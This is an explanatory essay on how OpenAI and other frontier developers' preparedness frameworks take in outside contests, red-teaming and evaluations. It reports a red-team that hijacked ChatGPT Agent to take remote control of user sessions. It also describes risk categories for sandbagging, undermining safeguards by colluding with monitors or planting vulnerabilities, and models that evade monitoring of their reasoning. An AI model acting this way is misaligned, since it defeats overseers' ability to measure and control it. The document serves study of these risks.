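# How outside competitions, red-teaming and evaluations feed into frontier AI developers' preparedness frameworks

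## What a preparedness framework is and where outsiders come in

A preparedness framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which catastrophic risks it monitors in its own models, how capable a model must become before stronger protections apply, and who in the company then decides what to do. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework, and OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework. The companies write these documents themselves and mostly judge their own compliance, but outsiders suggest risks, test models, attack the protections and check the companies' analysis.

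"Frontier" developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The term has no precise definition. In October 2023 OpenAI used it for models that would be more capable than the best then in existence. Another OpenAI definition, which appears in MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), covers models capable enough that they might put public safety at severe risk.

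OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the document, deals only with catastrophic outcomes, which it calls "severe harm" and defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Most problems with chatbots fall far below that threshold, and OpenAI handles them by other means. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, has a lower threshold. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would meet the companion's definition but not the Preparedness Framework's. When it published the companion in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of how it manages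 the most serious risks.

### Why write the rules before the danger arrives

The plainest reason for preparing early is that many protections take a long time to put in place, including security good enough to stop someone stealing the model, as OpenAI (2023) pointed out in the first version of its framework. A company that waits for a positive test result before working on them has started too late.

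Commercial pressure is another reason to decide in advance how much risk is too much. By the time a model is finished, the company has spent heavily on it and rivals may be about to release their own. OpenAI came close to admitting this in 2023, when it planned yearly safety drills partly to test how its responses would hold up under the pressures of its business and culture. The 2025 version of its framework gives these drills lower priority than continuous red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model or its protections fail. Past accidents are also a poor guide, since OpenAI noted in 2025 that protections against new kinds of severe harm may have to exist before the harm has ever happened.

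A framework written early relies on guesswork and can leave out its most important provisions. OpenAI called its own risk levels "speculative" in 2023. The 2025 version of its framework does not specify which safeguards would be sufficient for a model at Critical, the higher of its two thresholds, and requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company was still rewriting the framework at that point, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation.

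### From voluntary promises to written frameworks

In July 2023 seven companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, including having outsiders test their models before release. The commitments did not require any company to name a level of capability at which work must stop. That idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, which OpenAI credits with first proposing "Responsible Scaling Policies". Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It tied levels of capability to levels of protection, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs.

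OpenAI followed in October with a post that created a Preparedness team under Aleksander Madry. OpenAI gave the team the job of tracking and forecasting catastrophic risks and of writing a policy for them, and in the same post it invited the public to send in dangers the company might have missed, an open call it named the Preparedness Challenge. (The team's later fate is in dispute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relates that the Financial Times reported its disbanding in July 2026, and that OpenAI says the team remains.)

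OpenAI published the promised policy on 18 December 2023 as the Preparedness Framework (Beta). It had four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each had four levels (low, medium, high and critical). OpenAI would score every model before and after adding protections. It could release a model only if the later score was medium or below, and continue developing it only if that score was high or below.

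Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks of this kind, to define thresholds at which risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. The commitment on outsiders was much weaker. Signatories agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks.

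### The stages, in order

OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework in April 2025. Under the new version, the company first chooses which risks to cover. It measures some abilities for every major release (Tracked Categories) and keeps others under study (Research Categories). The Tracked Categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI systems' ability to speed up AI research. When choosing risks, OpenAI takes in feedback "where appropriate" from academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government.

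The company then sets thresholds for each tracked category. It writes a threat model, which explains how the ability could end in severe harm, and works back from that harm to the point where the danger rises. The High threshold marks an ability that significantly strengthens existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold marks one that opens a new route. Because a threshold describes what a model can do, or can help a person do, rather than a test score, somebody has to decide which tests will stand in for that description, and people can reasonably disagree about the choice.

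Measurement starts with automated tests. Each has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and give it the best tools and control software they have, because a determined attacker would do the same. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, receives the scores in a Capabilities Report. If the committee is unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include red-teaming by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by an outside organisation.

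OpenAI can still release a model that crosses the High threshold if the model's safeguards are good enough. The company lists how the planned release could lead to severe harm and matches safeguards to each possibility. It also sets how it will measure each safeguard and what counts as a pass. It considers harm from malicious users separately from harm that a misaligned model causes by itself. In 2023, OpenAI planned to rerun the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. It now calls that approach "flawed" and assesses each safeguard directly in a Safeguards Report.

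The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A committee of the board can then review the decision, and the board itself can reverse it. Release used to be the main checkpoint, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. The company reviews the framework at least once a year. Proposed changes go through the same committee and executives, with no formal role for any outside body.

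Suppose the developer of a hypothetical model called Heron tracks cybersecurity and sets the High threshold at carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended network without human help. It treats solving 60% of a set of simulated break-ins as a warning. Heron solves 52%. An outside laboratory then runs Heron with better tools, and it completes a full attack on a defended test network, so the committee classifies it as High. The developer adds refusal training and a monitor that blocks suspicious requests. Hired attackers take three days to find a prompt that defeats both. The developer repairs the monitor, and the attackers try again for two weeks without success. The committee recommends releasing Heron only to vetted customers, and the chief executive agrees. At the yearly review, the developer lowers the warning score to 45% because Heron reached the High threshold despite scoring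 below 60%. Outsiders therefore changed Heron's classification, one of its safeguards and the test itself. Without the laboratory's evaluation, the developer would have released Heron as an ordinary model.

### Kinds of external challenge

Outsiders can enter this sequence in several ways, and the word "testing" tends to blur them together.

| External challenge | What the outsiders do | Stage it informs | What it produces |
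|---|---|---|---|
| Open call for ideas | Propose dangers the developer has not listed | Choosing risks | Threat scenarios, some with a proof of concept |
| Bug bounty | Hunt for a defined kind of failure, for a reward | Testing safeguards | Failures the developer can reproduce and repair |
| Expert red-teaming | Attack a model or its safeguards with specialist skill | Measuring capability; testing safeguards | Working attacks, and a sense of the effort they take |
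| Third-party evaluation | Run their own tests of capabilities or safeguards | Measuring capability; testing safeguards | Results to set beside the developer's own |
| Review of methods | Examine the design of the developer's tests and the reasoning from them | Measuring capability; deciding | An opinion on whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
| Audit | Check reported results or conduct against a stated standard | Deciding; revising | A finding that the developer did, or did not, do what it claimed |

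Red-teaming and evaluations produce different kinds of evidence. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests frontier models, red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two security vulnerabilities and at first thought them useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken remote control of the computers the agent was using in that session and posed as the user on other websites. This result is excellent evidence about a safeguard, but it gives very little idea of whether the underlying model is near a capability threshold, which is a question for an evaluation.

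Real engagements also mix these kinds. In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations that would get "deep access" to its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. Both are third-party evaluations. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which is closer to a review of methods. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and this work doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table. The investigation of serious incidents, one of four types of outside assessment that OpenAI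 announced in September 2026, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, doesn't fit neatly either, because it starts after something has gone wrong and mostly informs revision.

"Audit" is the hardest of the terms to define. In 2023 OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations, either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the methodology, at intervals its own committee would choose. The 2025 version keeps independent audits for security controls, but its wording on capabilities and safeguards is looser. OpenAI will work with outside evaluators if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and "when available and feasible", and the Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to seek an independent opinion. Under the 2026 companion framework, OpenAI likewise "may solicit" outside input. Under these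 texts, outsiders mostly take part when the company chooses to invite them.

It is easier to show that a developer invited outside testers than to show that their findings changed a category, a threshold, a safeguard or a release. A developer can commission a test, thank the testers in print and release the model as planned, and sometimes that is the right response because the testers found nothing serious. Good evidence of influence would be a dated finding, a later change that addresses it, and some acknowledgement from the company that the finding led to the change. Companies rarely include such acknowledgements in their frameworks. In its 2025 version, OpenAI mentions outside consultations and research in general terms, but the specific sources it acknowledges are competitors. It says that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's policy and that Meta's framework partly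 informed its criteria for choosing risks. It does not credit any competition entry, red-team exercise or third-party evaluation by name with a change to the rules.

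## Which risks developers track and where they set the thresholds

OpenAI still applies version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, and used its thresholds to classify Astra in September 2026. By early December 2026 OpenAI had said a successor was coming but had not published one. In August it wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, and described most of the document as dating from 2023. That description is a bit misleading, since OpenAI redrew the categories and redefined the levels in April 2025. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning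 run continues, and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

### The five criteria

OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria: it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI has not published a list of which criteria each rejected risk failed, so some of the failures below are illustrations and others are inferred from what the company wrote about the risk.

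A risk is plausible if someone can trace a causal path from the AI capability to the severe harm. Cyberattacks meet this test because a model could find an unknown flaw in the software that controls a power grid, and an attacker could use it to shut the grid down for weeks in winter, killing people. The path is harder to trace for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. OpenAI's definition covers only severe harm that the model causes without using a capability from another Tracked Category, so someone would have to show how the model could harm thousands of people without a pathogen or a major hack. OpenAI decided that its threat models for this risk were not yet mature enough to make it a Tracked Category.

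A risk is measurable if OpenAI can build or borrow tests that closely track the potential for harm. Biological risks meet this criterion because specialists can write questions about each stage of making a weapon. OpenAI's tests cover five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), including how to troubleshoot laboratory processes. Nuclear risks probably don't meet the criterion, because the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, and OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting.

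The severity criterion uses the framework's ordinary definition of severe harm. An engineered epidemic would easily meet it, but a chatbot telling one patient to take ten times the right dose of a drug would not, even if the patient died. The same error repeated across a health system could in principle be severe enough, but it would also have to meet the last criterion, and a health system that notices the error can correct it.

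A harm can meet OpenAI's "net new" criterion even if somebody could already cause it. OpenAI asks whether the outcome was achievable "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" with tools available around 2021 and no frontier AI. A state laboratory could make a known pathogen in 2021, but the risk is net new if a model lets a person with basic technical training do it, because the threat actor has changed. Ordinary phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords) doesn't qualify, since criminals were already sending it cheaply and in bulk. A model that ran thousands of individually researched deceptions at once might qualify, because the scale and cost would have changed.

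The last criterion is that people feel the harm immediately, or that it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. OpenAI says AI self-improvement meets this criterion, describing it as a potentially irremediable acceleration that would be hard to track. A gradual loss of office jobs to automation would not meet it, even if it cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, because governments would have years to respond. Many of the AI harms that worry people most are also slow, so the framework leaves them for others to address.

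OpenAI also requires a risk to be measurable before tracking it, which makes it harder for outsiders to add to the list. Someone who identifies a new danger must persuade OpenAI that it is real and severe, and then somebody has to devise a test for it. Without a test, a good threat scenario can at most become a Research Category. An outside laboratory that builds the missing test may therefore do more to get a risk tracked than whoever first described it.

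OpenAI acknowledges Meta's framework as a partial source for the criteria, but does not specify which ones it took or how it changed them.

### What High and Critical mean

The table below gives close paraphrases of the two thresholds for each Tracked Category. A "zero-day exploit" is a working attack on a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about.

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
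|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control's Class A. Or, connected to tools and equipment, it completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. |
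| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyberattacks. It does so either by running whole operations by itself against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. | With tools but no human help, the model finds and builds working zero-day exploits, of every severity, for many hardened critical systems in real use. Or, given only a broad goal, it devises entirely new attack strategies and carries them out from start to finish against hardened targets. |
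| AI self-improvement | The model's effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers in 2024. | The model can fully automate AI research. The sign is either a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. |

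OpenAI's biological threshold depends on how much a model helps people compared with the tools of 2021. Suppose that 5 in 100 novices could complete a difficult laboratory step with those tools, 12 could do it with last year's model, and 16 can do it with this year's. The new model adds four successes over last year's model but eleven over the 2021 baseline. If OpenAI compared each model only with its predecessor, the danger could grow a little each year without any single release looking serious. The 2021 baseline avoids this problem, but it gets harder to reproduce over time because the control group has to work without AI tools that its members may use every day.

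OpenAI prioritizes biology over chemistry because biological weapons could do more damage, and it uses its biological tests as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology might therefore be harder to catch.

The cybersecurity thresholds use vague terms such as "reasonably hardened" and "many" systems, so two competent testers could watch the same model break into the same network and disagree about whether it had reached High. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on the AI Lab Watch blog, called the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but "underspecified". The reviewer was moderately worried about the thresholds, but had a more basic complaint that OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards work. In the reviewer's opinion, the document therefore "isn't much of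 a commitment".

A threshold defined by a test score is easier to check than one that describes an ability, but it would have needed rewriting every few months because tests quickly become too easy for new models. A description stays useful for longer, though someone has to judge whether a model meets it.

The self-improvement thresholds have a different weakness. OpenAI calls the fivefold speed-up a "lagging indicator" and gives the example of making progress equivalent to that from o1 to o3 in only four weeks. At that pace, three months of sustained acceleration would produce about three new model generations before OpenAI could confirm that the threshold had been reached. The other sign, a superhuman research-scientist agent, is meant to come earlier, but the framework does not define one.

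Outsiders can also do less to evaluate self-improvement than the other two categories. An independent laboratory can recruit novices for a biology study, and a government institute can build a network for a model to attack. But the High threshold for self-improvement depends on how productive OpenAI's own researchers are compared with 2024, and OpenAI holds the records needed to judge that. An outsider would need access to the staff or have to rely on the company's figures.

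The requirements for a model that reaches High differ by category. For biology, OpenAI must have strong security controls and must protect against misuse before an external release. For cybersecurity, it must meet both requirements and also have safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. OpenAI includes this third requirement because a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods could get around the sandboxes and monitors that OpenAI uses to control every other risk. For self-improvement, the table of thresholds lists only security controls at High.

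### The five Research Categories

Research Categories are areas that do not meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. They have no High or Critical threshold. OpenAI has committed to developing threat models and tests for them, and its Safety Advisory Group periodically reviews the findings and considers whether to recommend changes to the framework.

Long-range Autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. This includes deceiving people where the plan requires it. If a model is already High or Critical in any Tracked Category, OpenAI lists requiring a safeguards report on misalignment as the response. This partly fills the gap in the self-improvement requirements, although the framework calls the responses in this list only "potential".

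A model is sandbagging when it performs differently in a safety test from how it would in real conditions. Sandbagging threatens the measurements in every other category, because a model that hides its biological knowledge will look safe on a biology test. OpenAI would either find a way of testing that overcomes the behaviour or assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. That estimate would be hard to make because the model is concealing the ability in question.

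Undermining Safeguards covers models that act against their safeguards, for example by colluding with a model meant to supervise them or by planting vulnerabilities in the safeguards' code. If OpenAI found this behaviour in a model already rated High or Critical, it would have to show that the safeguards were adequate despite the behaviour.

OpenAI's planned response for Autonomous Replication and Adaptation is to make it a Tracked Category. For the remaining area, Nuclear and Radiological, OpenAI would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government.

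### From the 2023 list to the present one

Together, OpenAI's documents still cover all four categories of the 2023 framework, but only cybersecurity has kept both its name and its status. The last column of the table shows the companion Frontier Governance Framework.

| 2023 category | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked Category | Cyber offense, with three tiers |
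| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological and chemical: Tracked Category. Nuclear and radiological: Research Category | One category again, with three tiers that mostly concern biology and chemistry |
| Model autonomy | Self-improvement: Tracked Category. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication: Research Categories | Loss of control, with three tiers, largely exploratory |
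| Persuasion | Removed | Harmful manipulation, with no defined tiers |

OpenAI split its model autonomy category because it thought the category combined dangers that needed separate tests. One model might greatly accelerate AI research while under close supervision, and another might be able to keep itself running on stolen servers despite having little research ability. OpenAI also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels in 2025, saying they had played no operational role in its preparedness work.

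For cybersecurity and biology, the upper two tiers of the companion framework repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. The loss-of-control tiers are new. A Tier 1 model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of expert humans, and it deceives only in narrow situations when heavily prompted. A Tier 2 model roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection across several kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is escaping human control.

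Tier 2 is hard to test for because a model that could evade a range of evaluations might also evade the one meant to place it there. Deception in a test shows that the model has some deceptive ability, but a clean result becomes less reassuring as models improve. OpenAI describes the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except for the part on self-improvement, and says they may change substantially.

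### The dispute over persuasion

Persuasion was the only 2023 category that OpenAI removed from the framework altogether. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigned it instead to the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), limits on using OpenAI's products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations.

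OpenAI explained in the framework that persuasion did not fit the criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed a response from society as a whole. As examples of such a response, it cited its work with C2PA, a body that develops technical standards for showing where content came from, and its support for state legislation on the same subject in Florida and California.

There is a reasonable case for addressing influence campaigns through monitoring after release rather than testing before it. Whether a campaign succeeds depends on who runs it, how many accounts they control, what the audience already believes and whether anyone exposes it. Testing a model in a single conversation measures little of that. Once the model is in use, OpenAI can look for groups of accounts behaving suspiciously and shut them down, which may well prevent more harm than pre-release testing would.

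The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced, and pointed to the thresholds OpenAI had just abandoned. In the 2023 framework, a model was Critical for persuasion if it could create content strong enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. High was roughly the skill of someone able to change the direction of a country. thezvi argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that no response by society could deal with a model at the Critical level, even with advance warning, and that a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems. He accepted that other teams and society could handle persuasion at the Medium level. (He also asked OpenAI's own o3 model about the company's reasoning. It found the argument coherent but strategically unconvincing and recommended restoring persuasion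 at least as a Research Category, which is amusing but not much evidence.)

The objection is strongest against OpenAI's choice of remedies. Labeling a video as synthetic helps people who might otherwise be fooled by it, but not people who know they are talking to an AI and still find it extraordinarily convincing. However, thezvi's argument does not establish that any model could reach the 2023 Critical level, because people may be harder to persuade than that level would require.

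OpenAI's appeal to its criteria also doesn't explain why it didn't make persuasion a Research Category. Failing the criteria is a reason not to make persuasion a Tracked Category, but Research Categories fail them by definition. OpenAI could have kept studying persuasion without setting a threshold or delaying any release. It did keep part of it, since the definition of Long-range Autonomy includes successful social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access or information.

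Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. Google DeepMind (2025) said that version addresses risks in proportion to their severity and uses sharper definitions to identify the critical threats that need the strictest governance. The addition implies that the company thinks manipulation can become severe enough to warrant inclusion.

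OpenAI's companion framework brought the subject back in May 2026 under the same name, harmful manipulation, which it defines as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. But OpenAI set no tiers for it, called its approach exploratory, and repeated that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI's other framework still excludes manipulation, and neither framework sets a level of persuasive ability that would stop a release.

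### How other developers arrange their lists

Capability thresholds are now common across the industry. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published frontier safety policies, including Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, and identifies capability thresholds as one element to compare. The policies can still differ considerably in how they use thresholds and how much of the policy depends on them. Google DeepMind and Anthropic, OpenAI's closest counterparts in this area, both revised their policies in 2026.

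Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. The framework is based on Critical Capability Levels, which play a role similar to OpenAI's thresholds, and the company says it applies some protections before a model reaches them. In April it also added a second type of level, Tracked Capability Levels, for some domains.

The same revision merged the misalignment and machine-learning research domains, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on the Frontier Risk blog. OpenAI had separated these subjects in 2025, then put self-improvement back under loss of control in its companion framework a month after Google DeepMind's change. Separate categories let a developer write a specific test for each ability, while a combined one makes it harder to overlook the arguably more frightening case of a model that can do AI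 research and also has reasons to interfere with it.

Anthropic has moved furthest from organising its policy around levels. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly, it said, to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The main sections of version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, cover recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The AI Safety Levels, on which Anthropic built its original policy, appear in an appendix of notes.

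| Developer | Latest text | Main way of organising risk | Place for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | High and Critical thresholds in three Tracked Categories | Feedback on risks "where appropriate"; outside tests when OpenAI considers them warranted and feasible |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, April 2026 | Critical Capability Levels, with Tracked Capability Levels in some domains | Outside parties "where required or appropriate" |
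| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap | A section on external review of Risk Reports, covering the choice of reviewers, their access and the contents of a review |

Of the three, Anthropic's text defines the role of outside reviewers most clearly. The Frontier Risk analysis of Google DeepMind's framework welcomed the new capability levels and a stricter security standard, but found the governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

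### Where outsiders enter OpenAI's list

Experts outside OpenAI contribute information to its threat models, which the Safety Advisory Group then reviews and approves. OpenAI also says it will develop the Research Categories with external experts. When it released version 2, it thanked external researchers and industry peers for "invaluable insights" but did not name any of them or link an insight to a change. The published documents do not show whether any outside expert argued for moving nuclear weapons out of the Tracked Categories or against removing persuasion.

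The companion framework adds the European Commission to the bodies whose feedback OpenAI may take into account, and cites international and American standards for managing AI risk. These additions do not give any adviser a vote on which risk categories OpenAI tracks.

On most subjects, OpenAI can hire specialists, write its own tests and decide how much outside advice it wants. Nuclear weapons come closest to an exception because the relevant expertise is classified, so OpenAI plans to work with US national security officials on how to assess the risk.

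## Open calls for risks nobody has listed

OpenAI used public contests to look for dangers that its own staff had missed. In October 2023, it opened the Preparedness Challenge to collect ideas for catastrophic misuse of its models. In August 2025, it held a contest for working demonstrations of flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone could download.

### The 2023 Preparedness Challenge

On the entry form for its *Preparedness Challenge*, OpenAI told entrants to imagine they were malicious actors with unrestricted access to four systems: Whisper (speech transcription), Voice (text-to-speech), GPT-4V (image and text input) and DALL·E 3 (image generation). Entrants had to propose the "most unique, while still being probable" misuse that could be catastrophic. This is difficult because the most likely catastrophes tend to be ones people have already thought of. In OpenAI's example, an attacker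 uses GPT-4, Whisper and Voice to talk workers at critical infrastructure sites into installing malware, then shuts down the power grid.

Entrants had little room to make their case. They could write one answer of up to 20 words and another of up to 100, and link to a PDF of no more than three pages. They then had to imagine they had joined the Preparedness team and write two more answers, of up to 300 and 150 words. These were presumably for recruitment, because OpenAI said it would look for candidates for the new team among the top contenders.

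Up to ten entries would each win $25,000 in API credits, which pay for using OpenAI's models through its programming interface. The credits would be much more useful to a software developer than to an epidemiologist with no plans to build anything.

Entries closed on 31 December 2023, almost two weeks after OpenAI published the first version of its framework, so entries submitted after publication could not have affected that version's list of risks.

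OpenAI received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages. It graded them on technical rigor, uniqueness, the scale of the potential damage, and clarity. The best ones, according to the company, backed up the idea with a proof of concept and explained what an attacker would gain over doing the same thing without AI. OpenAI announced ten winners and listed nine of their topics:

- setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country
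- identifying private information that people discuss or release in public settings
- making it easier to reverse-engineer classified or sensitive information
- impeding people's access to medical care
- finding targets for blackmail and scams
- causing plane crashes
- using prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) to get dangerous responses
- running ransomware attacks at scale
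- interfering with a patient's medical dosage

Several of these fall within cybersecurity, which OpenAI was already tracking. Others, such as the financial crisis, had no obvious place in the 2023 framework.

The contest was part of OpenAI's work on "unknown unknowns", meaning risks that nobody has identified yet. In comments to NIST, the US standards agency, OpenAI said its framework commits it to watching for such risks. The company said the contest had revealed new types of risk and would help it improve its testing and mitigation. It did not specify which risks were new or which tests it would change.

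### The 70% who wrote about persuasion

Roughly 70% of entrants emphasized that OpenAI's models could make malicious actors more persuasive, describing online radicalization, polarization and political influence. None of the nine published titles is about any of these, although blackmail and scams come fairly close. OpenAI scored entries for uniqueness, which may explain the absence, since an idea that most entrants shared could not score well.

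OpenAI had given entrants some strong hints, so the 70% shouldn't be read as hundreds of people independently reaching the same conclusion. The post that launched the contest listed "individualized persuasion" first among the risks the new team would cover. Entrants had to imagine misusing tools for speech and pictures, which lend themselves to deception, and the one example on the form was about manipulating people. OpenAI could have measured how much that example affected the 70% by showing half the entrants one about biology instead.

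Some experimental evidence suggests that instructions matter in exercises of this kind. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods, then rewrote five sets of real instructions into 45 versions that varied in which harms they named and how specifically they described them. An AI attacker followed each version against five models, making 22,500 attacks in all. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they explicitly defined the harm. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the range of risks an exercise covers is a design decision rather than a discovery. But they used AI attackers and measured whether attacks worked, not which subjects people chose, so their results only indirectly support the idea that OpenAI's form steered its entrants towards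 persuasion.

OpenAI followed up on persuasion, at least for a while. When it announced the winners, it said it was studying AI's effect on persuasiveness and looked forward to sharing more. Its 2023 framework required a persuasion score for every model. The *GPT-4o System Card* and *o1 System Card*, the safety reports for two model families released in 2024, include evaluations under that framework. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework.

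The order of these events is well documented, but there is little documentation of whether the contest influenced them. Persuasion was on OpenAI's list before anyone entered the contest, so the entries could at most have strengthened the case for testing it. OpenAI justified removing persuasion by citing its criteria for severe harm, not studies showing that the entrants were wrong. The studies may have influenced the decision, but that is a guess.

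In the same comments to NIST, OpenAI described a large early study of whether GPT-4 gave people better access to information about creating biological threats than the internet did. Biology experts and students took part, and OpenAI found at most a mild improvement, too small to be conclusive. A comparable study of persuasion, presented with the 2025 decision to drop that category, would have let outsiders judge whether the decision was reasonable.

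Some outsiders have continued to test the risks that worried the entrants. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on the extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, even though no one tried to bypass its safeguards. The study tested whether the models were willing to persuade, not how persuasive they would be. A model that refuses to recruit for a terrorist group could still be extremely good at changing how people vote.

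### Three winning topics against the five criteria

A risk must meet five criteria to become a Tracked Category in OpenAI's 2025 framework. OpenAI judged the winning entries before these criteria existed and has not published an assessment of the entries against them. The table is a worked exercise, and the judgments in it are the author's own, based only on the entries' titles.

| Criterion | Financial crisis | Private information | Ransomware at scale |
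|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Probably, if the entrant can trace each step to the crisis | Yes for harm to individuals; doubtful for severe harm | Yes |
| Measurable | Probably not; nobody can run the test on a real economy | Yes; testers can count how often a model infers facts they already know | Yes, on a test network |
| Severe | Yes; losses could reach hundreds of billions of dollars | Probably not | Yes, if attacks hit enough hospitals or utilities |
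| Net new | Only if AI lets a smaller or poorer group do it | Probably, because AI cuts the cost per victim | Probably, because AI could replace scarce specialists |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Partly; a panic is fast, but central banks can respond | Yes; nobody can make a secret private again | Yes; the damage is immediate |
| Likely result | At most a Research Category | Outside the framework | Already part of cybersecurity |

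The financial crisis is the most frustrating of the three, because the harm is obviously large enough, but an entrant can't solve the problem of how to test for it in a three-page PDF. A tester could check whether a model writes convincing false rumors about a bank, but a good score would not show that depositors would believe them or that the government would fail to stop the panic.

An attacker who used private information to take $100 from each victim would need two billion victims to cause $200 billion of damage. The entry might still be very useful to the people at OpenAI who work on privacy.

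The ransomware entry could meet all five criteria and still not lead to a new category, since OpenAI already has one for cyberattacks. It might improve a threat model or suggest a better test, but an outsider would probably never find out, because such changes rarely appear in the framework itself.

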